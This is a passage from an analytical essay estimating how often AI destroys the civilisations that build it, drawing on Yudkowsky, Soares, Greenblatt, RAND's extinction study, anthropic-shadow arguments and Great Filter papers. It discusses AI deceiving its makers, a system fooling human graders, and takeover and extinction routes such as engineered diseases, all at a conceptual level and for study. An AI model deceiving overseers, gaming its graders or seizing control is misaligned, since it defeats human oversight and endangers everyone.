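*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 reply to the book, argues that evolution's goal has survived into the modern world better than Yudkowsky allows, because most people still want children, and often specifically their own. It also points out that AI models trained to follow instructions in one narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in other languages and in programming. It suggests this happens because the models already had the concept of following instructions before that training.

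These AI systems had a concept of their makers' instructions because engineers had first trained them on a huge amount of human writing. Another species might instead build AI that learns without examples from its makers, as the program AlphaZero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Such an AI would have no ready-made concept of its makers' instructions to build on.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has also replied to the book, thinks an AI could be reliable enough even if its motives were strange. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he is more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he shares their alarm that we might have to trust machines cleverer than we are to be reliable despite such motives.

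### The first dangerous attempt

Yudkowsky thinks nearly all of the danger comes from having to succeed on what he calls the first critical try, when an AI first becomes able to kill everyone. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. They can't let an AI kill everyone and then penalise it in training, so they have to train it while it is weak and hope that its good behaviour lasts. He thinks humans would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

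In his review, Steven Adler explains the book's comparison with a spacecraft landing on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the landing in tests, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they failed to anticipate something.

No species gets a second attempt after extinction. But this implies a high f only if experience with weak machines is also a poor guide to strong ones. Yudkowsky expects that it is, partly because some problems, such as machines deliberately deceiving their makers, may appear only at high intelligence. He argues that if deception appears about as early as the average problem, around half of all the problems will first appear when a machine may already be hiding things.

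*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a way to get from weak to strong AI without one large jump in capability. Developers would first build an AI that they could trust with research projects that take a human expert a year. They would ask it to build a successor trustworthy enough for two-year projects, which would then build one for harder work, and so on. No AI would have to align one much more capable than itself. The first AI could supervise a more capable one by, for example, asking it to forecast past events whose outcomes only the supervisor knew.

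Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI capable of solving the alignment problem would have to surpass human geniuses, and by then it would be too dangerous to trust. According to a post replying to the book, many copies of an AI that can carry out year-long projects would be enough. A commenter on the post objects that making even the first such AI trustworthy is the problem to be solved. The commenter recalls an early experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because the human graders couldn't tell the difference. An AI might similarly learn to produce convincing arguments for a bad alignment plan.

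The proposal's success depends on how the risk of failure changes from one handover to the next. If each handover succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of 100 succeeds about 37% of the time. But the author expects trustworthiness to increase along the way. If the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves with every handover, the whole chain succeeds about 81% of the time, even if it is very long. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

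Any species could use the method if its AI improved in small steps and the species had time to check each generation before building the next. The method would help much less if the AI made a sudden leap. Yudkowsky expects fast gains that break many safeguards at once, whereas Grace points out that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research can be slow or fast.

### Rivals in a hurry

On Earth that time may be short. *AGI Ruin* assumes that five other groups will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, because suitable computer chips are everywhere and researchers publish their methods. Even if the most powerful groups all held back, weaker ones would eventually catch up. Yudkowsky thinks only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both chips and software would remove the deadline.

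This premise is the most closely tied to our own circumstances, because it depends on how many groups can build AI, how easily knowledge spreads and whether anyone can enforce a ban. A weaker version would apply to any species with several groups competing to build AI, but how common such species are is a question about societies rather than AI.

Yudkowsky allows that worlds could differ greatly in how carefully they prepare. He says a surviving version of humanity would have had a written plan decades before the danger arrived, and half the people who went into string theory would have worked on alignment instead. He still thinks many of these better-prepared worlds would die. He adds that meeting a deadline with unlimited retries, or succeeding on a single try with unlimited time, would each be a terrible challenge by historical standards.

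### From superhuman AI to extinction

A hostile superintelligence can drive its makers extinct only if it can overpower them. In Yudkowsky's scenario, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then persuades or bribes someone to mix the products. The mixture becomes the first stage of a microscopic factory.

Grace thinks such stories overrate individual intelligence, because humans are powerful mainly through sharing discoveries and accumulating them over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. So we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to outdo a whole society.

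She also notes that corporations have goals that differ from ours and abilities far beyond any individual's, but few people expect them to kill everyone. If the argument for AI doom also applies to corporations, it must be missing something.

Any civilisation able to build superintelligence has presumably accumulated knowledge as humanity has, so the point about shared discoveries should hold elsewhere too. But it applies best to AI only slightly better than its makers, and Grace grants that AIs would probably be better than people at absorbing what a society knows and at working together. Shared discoveries give a species more time to react but don't make it safe. The comparison with corporations may not apply elsewhere, since human corporations consist of people who need the rest of humanity.

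Killing every member of a species could also be hard. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team studied how an AI might do it. They concluded that using all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species.

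The team did find two ways an AI might cause extinction. One was a combination of engineered diseases, if the AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. The other was releasing a few hundred million tonnes of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. Either way, the AI would need to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed.

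These results depend on humans numbering about eight billion and living all over the planet. The same disease would leave only a thousand survivors in a species of ten million. Vermeer also writes that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, so they leave out the case that worries Soares most. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about us, "we tend to die as a side effect".

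In his Redwood Research notes on fatalities, Ryan Greenblatt accepts this danger but thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. He sees a roughly 20% chance that a slight reason would not be enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or because several AIs are racing each other to expand.

After allowing for stronger reasons as well, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial growth kills everyone at 15%. The rest of his overall 25% estimate comes from deaths during the takeover and from AIs that want people dead. The commenter who doubted that an AI would care even slightly puts the chance that it would at 10 to 15% at most. With that figure in place of Greenblatt's 85%, most takeovers would end in extinction.

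Any AI that can spread through space has vastly more to gain there than on its makers' planet, so it would give up little by sparing them. Whether it cares about them could vary between civilisations, since it may depend on how they trained it. One of Greenblatt's reasons for an AI to spare its makers, a possible reward from aliens, also depends on f. If most civilisations survived their own AI, many aliens might be around to offer a reward, but if f were close to 100%, the reward would have to come from other AIs that cared enough to offer one.

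### How much carries over to other species

The table sorts the premises by how widely they apply, along with the main objection to each.

| Premise | Who it applies to | Main objection | Who the objection could protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence can serve almost any goal | Any maker of minds | A hostile mind may be possible but unlikely | Nobody, unless the makers' methods favour safe goals |
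| Most long-term goals make power useful | Any maker of minds | Useful machines may have short-term or limited goals | Species that want only limited machines |
| Training selects behaviour and leaves the goal open | Any maker who trains by trial and error | Learned goals may be close enough | Any species with plenty of good training examples |
| The first dangerous attempt allows no retry | Any maker of minds | Each AI could align a slightly stronger one | Any species whose AI improves gradually and that has time to check it |
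| Rivals leave too little time | Earth's present companies, and species with similar competition | Builders could agree to wait | Species that can enforce an agreement |
| Superintelligence can overpower its makers | Any maker of minds, if the AI's lead is large | Power comes from whole societies | Most species, but perhaps only for a while |
| An AI in control kills its makers | Any maker whose AI is indifferent to them | Sparing them costs almost nothing | Any species whose AI cares about it slightly |

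Most of the case that AI could cause extinction applies to other species too, but mainly as conditional claims. If a superintelligence has far-reaching goals that conflict with its makers' survival, it is dangerous to them on any planet, and they can't try again after it kills them. How often civilisations build such a machine depends largely on whether training goes wrong and whether rivals rush, and those premises hold only if other species resemble us.

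Competition depends mostly on local conditions, but whether trial and error produces safe goals may be a fact about learning that is much the same everywhere. Suppose 80% of civilisations that build AI train it by trial and error, and the other 20% face a 10% risk of extinction. Then f, the share of these civilisations that AI kills, is 74% if trial and error kills 90% of those that use it, and 6% if it kills only 5%.

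## How other civilisations might differ from ours

Nate Soares expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone on Earth, but he is more hopeful about alien civilisations. In a 2022 essay arguing that superintelligence is necessary but far from sufficient for an amazing future, he guesses that misaligned AI destroys about a third of technologically advanced alien species.

His reasons are brief. He has a general sense that alignment is "hard but not that hard". He also guesses that a fair number of species, when they reach our level of technology, are smarter than humans, more coherent in their thinking, or better at acting together. A species with a hive mind would probably find alignment easier because it wouldn't need to rush. Because species could be better equipped than us in several separate ways, and all have a strong interest in surviving, he expects many to solve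 alignment.

Soares calls his figure of one third a wild guess and says he doesn't have much of an argument for it. He adds in a footnote that he would be inclined to go lower if the one evolved species we have seen didn't seem bent on destroying itself. His figure is also a share of all technologically advanced species, whereas f counts only those that build superintelligence. If a fifth of advanced species never build it, a third of all advanced species is about 42% of those that do.

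A reader of the essay thought even this was far too optimistic. The reader argued that the last century could have gone many ways that would have left humanity extinct or reduced to barbarism. Most species, on this view, succumb to a nuclear war like the one humanity avoided in the Berlin and Cuban crises, or to a pandemic much worse than COVID-19, such as one that sterilises its victims. The reader added that since Soares thinks AI will probably kill us, he should expect it to kill most of the species that survive those earlier dangers.

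The earlier dangers don't raise f, because a species that dies in a nuclear war never builds superintelligence. They might lower it by removing reckless species first. Suppose half of all species are careful and half are reckless, and 90% of the careful ones and 30% of the reckless ones survive their early crises. Suppose also that AI would then kill 10% of the careful species and 80% of the reckless ones. Without the crises, f would be 45%. With them, three quarters of the species that go on to build superintelligence are careful, and f is 27.5%. If surviving a crisis is mostly luck, the mix stays the same and so does f.

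The reader's other point, which is harder to answer, is that if humanity is a typical species, a high risk of AI-caused extinction here is a reason to expect a high risk elsewhere. Soares's argument requires humanity to be unusually badly placed, so it depends heavily on how other species might differ from us.

### Traits that could matter

The philosopher Nick Bostrom lends some support to Soares's suggestion that others may be cleverer. He writes that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*). He thinks we filled that niche because we got there first.

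Other civilisations plausibly started out about as intelligent as ours. Human brains evolved over millions of years and civilisation took only a few thousand, so our ancestors had little time to become more intelligent between being barely able to start a civilisation and having one. The same goes for any species that evolves gradually. To expect more intelligent aliens, we need some reason to think their civilisation was delayed after they became intelligent enough to start it. An intelligent sea creature, for example, can't light a fire or smelt metal, and its descendants might become much more intelligent before any of them found another route to industry.

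A more intelligent species would also build dangerous AI sooner. Bostrom wrote for Edge that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. A species twice as quick at alignment research might also be twice as quick at building AI, and would then be no safer. Intelligence lowers f only if it helps more with safety than with capability. It may do so, because engineers can make a machine more capable by trial and error but get only one attempt at controlling a machine that could kill them all, so control depends more on thinking ahead.

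Political unity removes the pressure of a race. Bostrom writes in his book that with enough independent builders, "some little idiot is bound to press the ignite button". If 20 groups each have a 10% chance of going ahead recklessly, the chance that all of them hold back is about 12%, whereas a single government with the same 10% chance has a 90% chance of holding back. But a single government has no outside critics to object if it wrongly decides that its AI is safe, and a hive mind might have no critics at all. Dividing development among many groups offers little protection against extinction, because one group's superintelligence could kill everybody, whereas in most industries one company's failure leaves the others standing.

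Lifespan affects how much a species gains by hurrying. A sixty-year-old human who hopes AI will cure the diseases of old age gains nothing from a cure that arrives in a century, but someone who expects to live for five thousand years can wait. However, long lives could also keep the same rulers and professors in place for millennia, and a wrong theory of alignment might last as long as they did. Living longer also doesn't help if everything else slows down in proportion. A species that lives ten times as long as we do and works at a tenth of the speed has a deadline ten times as far off, but it needs 500 years for what would take us 50, so it is no safer than we are.

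The order in which technologies arrive could matter as much as the traits of the species. Humans built nuclear weapons and the first electronic computers within a few years of each other in the 1940s. Another species might have nuclear weapons for three centuries before it builds a computer, and learn in that time how to keep a dangerous technology under joint control. Or the long armed stand-off might leave its states too suspicious to trust one another to hold back on AI. A species that learned to enhance its own brains first would have better minds working on both alignment and building AI.

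Civilisations might also differ in the cost of computing. On Earth it fell for decades, until many companies could afford to train large AI models. If it stayed high elsewhere, perhaps because suitable materials were scarce, fewer groups could build superintelligence and everyone else could watch them more easily. High costs would also discourage training by trial and error, which uses a great deal of computing, and favour machines that their makers understood. But a sudden fall in cost would then be dangerous. Researchers would already have spent years improving their programs, so AI might go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful with few intermediate systems to learn from.

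Each of the five traits can raise or lower the risk, so we can't infer from them whether the typical species is safer than ours. But they make it likely that species differ a good deal. If those differences affect which species survive, f is unlikely to be very close to 0% or 100%.

### A species short of time

Several of these traits affect f by changing how long a species has between recognising the danger and building superintelligence. To illustrate, suppose every species needs 50 years of safety work and the time available follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the median is 200 years and the standard deviation is 1 in the natural logarithm, about two thirds of species have between 74 and 544 years.

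In this world, a species fails if it has less than 50 years. The share that fail is Φ(ln(50/200)) = Φ(−1.39), or about 8%, where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve below z. A species with only 20 years is among the unluckiest 1%.

In a second world, the median is 20 years and everything else is the same. About 82% of species fail there, and having 20 years is ordinary.

The probability density at 20 years is about 14 times as high in the second world as in the first (the ratio is e raised to half the square of ln 10). If we learned that humanity has 20 years, someone who had thought the two worlds equally likely should become about 93% confident that we live in the second, and should expect AI to kill about 77% of the civilisations that build it.

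Anyone who says that doom is rare elsewhere and likely here has to accept the 14 to 1 odds against that combination. If "rare" means an f below 5%, the median has to be about 260 years, and the odds against rise to about 27 to 1. A person could still hold the view, but they would need strong grounds for it that don't come from our own case, or specific evidence that our position is extremely unusual. If we knew, for instance, that cheap computing almost never arrives as early as it did on Earth, we could infer little about other species from our shortage of time.

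The evidence counts much less against Soares's own combination. If a third of species fail, the median species has about 77 years, and about 9% have 20 years or less. The evidence then favours the second world by only about 2.5 to 1. Humanity would be in roughly the worst-placed quarter of the species that die, which is quite believable bad luck.

How surprising our bad luck is also depends on how much species vary. With a standard deviation of 2 and a median of 200 years, having 20 years favours a median of 20 over one of 200 by only about 2 to 1, because such a wide spread makes unlucky species common. For the same reason, 24% of species now fail instead of 8%. Letting the amount of safety work vary has a similar effect. If the work needed also follows a lognormal distribution, with a median of 50 years and a standard deviation of 1, and is independent of the time available, about 16% of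 species fail in the first world. Assuming more variation therefore makes our bad luck less surprising, but it also weakens the claim that doom is rare.

The calculation treats humanity as a random draw from all the species that build superintelligence, and philosophers disagree about when that is justified. Also, nobody knows whether we have 20 years, or whether 50 would be enough.

### Separate human societies

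No one can compare technological species, but human societies that had little or no contact with each other come closest to running history more than once. People in the Fertile Crescent, China, New Guinea, Mesoamerica and the Andes all took up farming independently within roughly the past 12,000 years, after our species had lived without it for more than 200,000. The end of the last ice age probably contributed to the similar timing, since it changed the climate for all of them at about the same time. Writing began independently in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, and perhaps in Egypt.

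The order of inventions was less regular. The peoples of Eurasia and the Americas had almost no contact for more than ten thousand years, and both built cities, states and calendars. But Mesoamericans put wheels on toy animals and, as far as archaeologists can tell, never on carts. The Inca ran an empire without what most scholars would call writing, keeping records on knotted cords instead. Writing appeared in the Americas more than two thousand years later than in Mesopotamia, a gap far longer than the 50 years in the example.

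Human history also offers evidence about the effect of political unity. Between 1405 and 1433 the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven fleets across the Indian Ocean, and then the court ended the voyages. No rival Chinese state could take them up. In Europe, Columbus found a sponsor in Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. As Soares would expect, a united China was able to stop a technology programme in a way that a divided Europe was not. But the Chinese court ended the voyages for reasons other than danger, so the example shows only that a single government can stop a programme, not how often it would do so at the right time.

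These societies were all human, so they show how much culture, geography and chance can change history while biology stays the same. The differences between alien species are presumably at least as large. These societies provide no evidence about the most recent stage, industrialisation, because it began in Britain and spread to other countries before any of them had started it independently. We can't tell whether China or Peru would have industrialised in two more centuries or twenty.

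Scientists often make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both worked out natural selection. It is therefore risky for a species to rely on a few researchers withholding what they find, since someone else will probably find it too. These cases are weaker evidence that aliens would make the same discoveries as us, because the human discoverers had usually read many of the same books.

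Some discoveries also arrive decades later than they could have. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but biologists largely ignored them until three of them reached similar results in 1900. Those 34 years are short compared with a planet's history, but if a similar accident delayed AI and not safety research, a species with 20 years would have 54, which is enough for it to survive in the example.

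### Innovations that evolved more than once

Biology offers many more examples of repeated innovation, in lineages that differ far more than any two human societies do. *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (Vermeij, 2006) compares 23 innovations that biologists had generally thought unique with 55 that had evolved more than once. The first group includes the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language (UC Davis), and the second includes eyes, ears, venom injection and multicellular bodies (Live Science).

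Most of the supposedly unique innovations are more than half a billion years old, and many of the repeated ones are much younger. Vermeij thinks this is largely because evidence that the older innovations evolved more than once has disappeared. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) describes his test. He looked at groups that had evolved the same innovation separately and fairly recently, such as a tooth-like part of the shell that some sea snails use to catch prey. Of the groups with a fossil record, 50 to 75% had five species or fewer. Small groups easily die out, and after a billion years nobody would know they had existed.

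Mills and colleagues illustrate the point with the amoeba *Paulinella*. More than a billion years ago, the ancestor of algae and land plants took in a bacterium that lived on sunlight, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. *Paulinella* did much the same with a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three known species of *Paulinella* live on light. If they had evolved and died out in the distant past, we would almost certainly not recognise them as a second case.

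An early success can also prevent later ones. The ability to live on light evolved twice, using a different chemical each time. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that the first two origins left no room for a third, even if a third could otherwise have evolved easily. Britain's early lead in industry raises a similar difficulty. Because industry spread from there, we can't tell how many other societies would have industrialised independently.

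Vermeij concludes that innovations such as photosynthesis, bones and even language would reappear if life started over, though at different times and in somewhat different forms. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould held that the history of life depends on so many improbable events that a repeat is extremely unlikely.

A species probably needs something like language to build superintelligence. Language is a difficult case for Vermeij because it appeared too recently for hundreds of millions of years of fossil loss to explain why it seems unique. Mills and colleagues suggest that here too the first species may have prevented others from succeeding. Humanlike intelligence could have evolved several times among our relatives, and our own ancestors may have driven the others to extinction. Whether they did this to the Neanderthals is still disputed.

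Extending findings about life on Earth to life elsewhere is also risky, because aliens presumably share no ancestor with us. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* says that species facing similar conditions are less likely to arrive at the same solution the more distantly related they are, because they start with different bodies and chance makes them diverge further. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* contrasts Vermeij's view with a study by Conte and colleagues, who found that lineages reuse the same genetic route less often the longer they have been separate. The two may be compatible, since species can evolve similar traits in different ways, as octopuses and humans did with good eyes.

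Even if Vermeij is right that useful features evolve repeatedly, f depends more on behaviour. Eyes keep evolving because light behaves the same way everywhere. Rivalry may be nearly as widespread, because natural selection works through competition. Soares expects evolved aliens to have more in common with us than AIs do, since similar processes shaped their values. If that includes our habit of splitting into hostile groups, his estimate of one third looks too low.

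A hive-mind species would have some precedent on Earth, where ants, termites and naked mole-rats separately evolved tightly cooperative colonies. None of them has built machines. Ant colonies also fight one another, so a species with many hives might be as divided as humans are among nations.

### Near misses and the anthropic shadow

The reader who answered Soares relied on crises that humanity survived. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had no contact with Moscow. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

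None of these crises led to nuclear war, which is evidence against the impression they give that most species would have blown themselves up by now. If three such crises each had a 50% chance of ending in nuclear war, we had a 12.5% chance of avoiding it every time. If each had a 1% chance, we had a 97% chance. Avoiding war all three times therefore favours 1% over 50% by nearly 8 to 1, though it hardly helps us choose between 1% and 5%.

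A well-known objection is that we could not have found a record of our own extinction, so a record without one proves little. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, develop this into a general warning about estimates of catastrophic risk. The "shadow" is the set of past events we can't observe because they would have left nobody to observe them. In their simplest model a catastrophe happens with probability P, and a species hit by it survives with probability Q. Among species that are still alive, the share that had the catastrophe is

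PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

If each of a thousand planets has a 50% chance of being hit by a catastrophe, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one, about 500 planets would escape and 50 would live through it. A survey of the 550 survivors would find that 50 of them, or about 9%, had been hit, which underestimates the true rate by a factor of 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that a species that estimates the rate from its own past will be overconfident. For events that are certain to kill everyone, they think it should place no confidence in such estimates.

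In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic but says it should not change our estimates. Long survival is itself evidence that catastrophes are rare, and he argues that this cancels the bias.

A numerical example shows the cancellation. Suppose a species has lived through eleven periods with one catastrophe, and its chance of surviving each catastrophe is 10%. We compare catastrophe rates of one in two per period and one in eleven. Among species that survive, a record with exactly one catastrophe is about 4 times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower rate. Together, these favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1, the same ratio we get by just comparing how well each rate predicts one catastrophe in eleven periods.

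Thomas supports this with an imaginary Martian who lives in no danger and studies Earth's geological record. Unlike us, she could have discovered that we were extinct. But she has the same facts about eruptions on Earth as we do, so Thomas thinks her estimate should match ours. He also considers a researcher studying whether a diet is good for the heart. If she seeks out people aged 100 who follow it, she learns nothing from their long lives, because she would have found such people whether or not the diet helped. If she picks her subjects at random when they are young and they all reach 100, she learns a lot. Thomas claims that our own survival is informative in the same way as the survival of the randomly chosen subjects.

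His argument seems right, because we should compare hypotheses by how probable each makes the whole record, including the fact that someone is here to read it.

Thomas holds that we should match our confidence to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many people ever exist. He grants that this premise is bound to be controversial, and it conflicts with some rules for reasoning from one's own existence.

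The dispute matters less for nuclear near misses than it first appears, because the anthropic shadow hides only events that leave no observers. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, as Vermeer's team at RAND concluded, so the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is evidence on either view. Secrecy distorts the record of near misses more than survivorship does. Arkhipov's part became widely known only about forty years after the event, and there may be other close calls that no government has disclosed.

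A survey of living aliens, however, would leave out extinct civilisations, just as the survey of the 550 planets does.

### The ozone treaty

Humanity has also dealt with a global danger before it became a disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the gases, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified it.

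Rival states agreed on a treaty to limit ozone-depleting gases thirteen years after the first warning, during the Cold War and without a hive mind or a world government. But the problem was unusually easy. A few companies made most of the gases and could develop substitutes, and scientists could measure the damage while there was still time to reverse it. The same states signed a convention on climate change in 1992, but their combined carbon dioxide emissions kept rising for decades.

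How well a species coordinates depends on the problem as well as on the species. AI looks harder to coordinate on than ozone depletion in most respects. The expected profits are far larger, AI has no substitute, and the worst damage might be sudden and irreversible. A species would have a better chance if its early AIs failed in ways that were alarming, easy to measure and survivable, as the ozone hole over Antarctica was. Whether it gets such a warning may depend more on how its AI happens to develop than on how clever or united the makers are.

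## Whether AI could explain the silent sky

A civilisation that survived its own AI might eventually spread to other stars and build things we could see. Astronomers have found no sign of one. Some researchers suspect the reason is that AI usually kills civilisations before they can spread.

### AI as the Great Filter

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) gives the most detailed version of this idea. Garrett, a radio astronomer, assumes that other technological civilisations arise in the Milky Way and all develop AI early on. AI can improve quickly because it depends mainly on data and computing power. Settling another planet takes much longer because colonists need a great deal of energy, better materials and protection from a harsh environment. Garrett therefore expects a typical species to build superintelligence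 while it still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can kill everyone.

In one such disaster, rival states give AI a role in their defences and accidentally start a nuclear war. In another, a superintelligence comes to see its makers as a nuisance and releases a deadly virus. The nuclear war might happen before anyone builds superintelligence, in which case it would not count towards f. Garrett thinks colonies on several planets would make a species safer, because the others could learn from the loss of one. Colonies would help less against a superintelligence that could follow its makers into space.

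Garrett infers that a typical civilisation sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years, and he uses this as the lifetime L in the Drake equation. He takes 0.1 a year as the combined value of the star formation rate and the factors for planets, and another 0.1 for the factors for life, intelligence and technology. The number of civilisations now sending signals in our galaxy is then

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01L,

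which comes to one or two. He adds that large radio telescopes see only a small patch of sky at a time, so they would probably miss a mere handful of civilisations.

The short lifetime in this calculation comes from Garrett's argument about AI, not from astronomical observations. The result shows that short lifetimes are compatible with silence, but long ones may be too. Garrett acknowledges that the second 0.1 is optimistic and that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If it were one in a billion, the galaxy would contain an average of 0.1 civilisations at a time even if each lasted a billion years.

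If the optimistic values are right, AI can explain the silence only if it destroys almost every civilisation. As in Sagan's estimate, a few long-lived survivors would account for most of the average lifetime. If 1% lasted a hundred million years, N would be about 10,000. Garrett's values also imply that a new civilisation appears in the galaxy every century, or 50 million over the past five billion years. If AI killed 99.9999% of those, 50 would survive, and the oldest would have had ample time to cross the galaxy.

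The explanation would also have to account for the silence of millions of AIs. Garrett notes that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to exploring space. In his conclusion, the disaster destroys both the makers and their machines, which is plausible for a nuclear war, but he doesn't explain why a superintelligence that had killed its makers with a virus would also die.

In *Could AI be the Great Filter*, Bailey (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. He cites a 2019 estimate that humanity's annual chance of extinction from natural causes is below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. He argues that climate change is slow enough for a species to respond, and that nuclear weapons take rare expertise to build and humanity has already lived with them for decades. He considers AI a better candidate for the Great Filter because it spreads easily and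 nobody fully understands it. He compares superintelligence to a second intelligent species on the same planet, and notes that Neanderthals did not survive long alongside modern humans.

Bailey also has to rule out the possibility that life rarely begins. He assumes that Earth is an average planet of its kind, so life should be common on planets like it. But every species that asks this question lives on a planet where life began, however few such planets there are. Our existence therefore can't show that Earth is typical in this respect, and without that assumption Bailey's argument doesn't rule out the possibility that life is rare.

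He then suggests that the Great Filter might be AI created by some alien species, now moving through space and killing any biological rivals that reveal themselves. That would explain why we hear from no living aliens, but not why we see no sign of the AI.

### Why a hostile AI should be visible

Robin Hanson, who introduced the idea of the Great Filter, wrote that we should allow for a substantial chance of some future disaster that stops us from making visible use of the resources in space. But he added that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

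Gregory Lewis expanded on the remark in a 2012 LessWrong post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, and published a version on his own website in 2015 as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. The filter concerns whether life spreads, so a superintelligence that kills its makers and then colonises the galaxy has passed it, even though its makers have not. If many civilisations had ended this way, we should see their machines spreading, or the machines should already have reached us and killed us.

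Lewis concluded that anyone who worries that most of the filter still lies ahead of humanity should doubt that expanding AI is the main danger, since the many civilisations that reached our stage have left no such AIs behind. Conversely, people who are sure that AI is the main danger should think most of the filter is behind us, because few civilisations can have reached our stage. Lewis credited Katja Grace with a fuller discussion two years earlier. A commenter replied that people at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) had always thought that hostile AI makes the silence harder to explain.

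Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the probe estimates described earlier, summarised the argument in 2014. An AI could easily colonise the universe, he wrote, so the filter that keeps the sky empty must act before a species can build one. If AI is easy to build, humanity is already close to building it and must have passed the filter. So either the filter is early or AI is hard to build. Some readers pointed out a third possibility, that species tend to die when they are just about to build AI. Others suggested that an AI might destroy its makers and have no goal of spreading into space.

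Even if the objection is entirely right, AI doom could still be the usual outcome. Lewis gives an example in which a planet has one chance in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) of producing intelligent life, which then has one chance in ten of surviving superintelligence. In that case f is 90%, but the sky is silent because hardly any planets produce anyone who could build AI.

An f of 90% would also account for very little of the filter needed to explain the silent sky. In the example from Wilman and colleagues described earlier, about one case in 10²² gets through. Even if the AIs that killed their makers never left home, an f of 90% would account for only one of those 22 factors of ten, and an f of 99.9% for three. The rest of the filter must come from something else, and most of it probably acts before a civilisation exists.

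### When silence is evidence about f

Whether the silence is evidence about f depends on how many civilisations there were to see and what happened after their AI arrived. Let M be the expected number of civilisations that built superintelligence near enough and long enough ago that we would have noticed them by now if they had spread visibly. Let a be the probability that such a civilisation leads to visible expansion if its AI kills it, and b the probability if it survives.

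A typical builder then leads to visible expansion with probability fa + (1 − f)b. Multiplying this by M gives the number of visible expansions we should expect. If civilisations arise independently and each is individually improbable, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of getting none is e raised to minus the expected number. So

P(silence) = exp(−M[fa + (1 − f)b]).

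Dividing this probability at one value of f by its value at another gives the likelihood ratio:

P(silence | f₁) / P(silence | f₂) = exp(M(b − a)(f₁ − f₂)).

The table compares an f of 90% with an f of 10% under different assumptions.

| M | a | b | Chance of silence if f is 90% | Chance of silence if f is 10% | What silence favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 41% | 1.7% | f of 90%, by about 24 to 1 |
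| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1% | 1.1% | neither |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7% | 41% | f of 10%, by about 24 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 99.8% | 99.2% | f of 90%, by about 1.006 to 1 |

When a and b are equal, f drops out of the formula. Lewis has this case in mind, where a hostile AI is as conspicuous as a thriving civilisation. Silence is then evidence that there are few builders, but it isn't evidence about how many of them die. If hostile AIs spread more often than survivors do, perhaps because survivors prefer to leave other planets alone, silence is evidence for a low f.

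Garrett's idea needs the conditions in the first row: several builders nearby, AIs that seldom spread after killing their makers, and survivors that usually spread. Silence is strong evidence for that idea under those conditions, but it is almost no evidence if M is 0.01, because the sky would then be silent whatever AI did.

Nobody knows M, and this uncertainty alone removes most of the evidence that silence gives about f. Suppose someone thinks M is equally likely to be 5 or 0.01, and keeps the favourable values of a and b. The chance of silence is then about 70% if f is 90% and about 50% if f is 10%, a ratio of only 1.4. If they also thought the two values of f equally likely, silence would raise their confidence in the higher one to just 58%. It would change their view of M much more, cutting the probability that M is 5 from 50% to about 18%.

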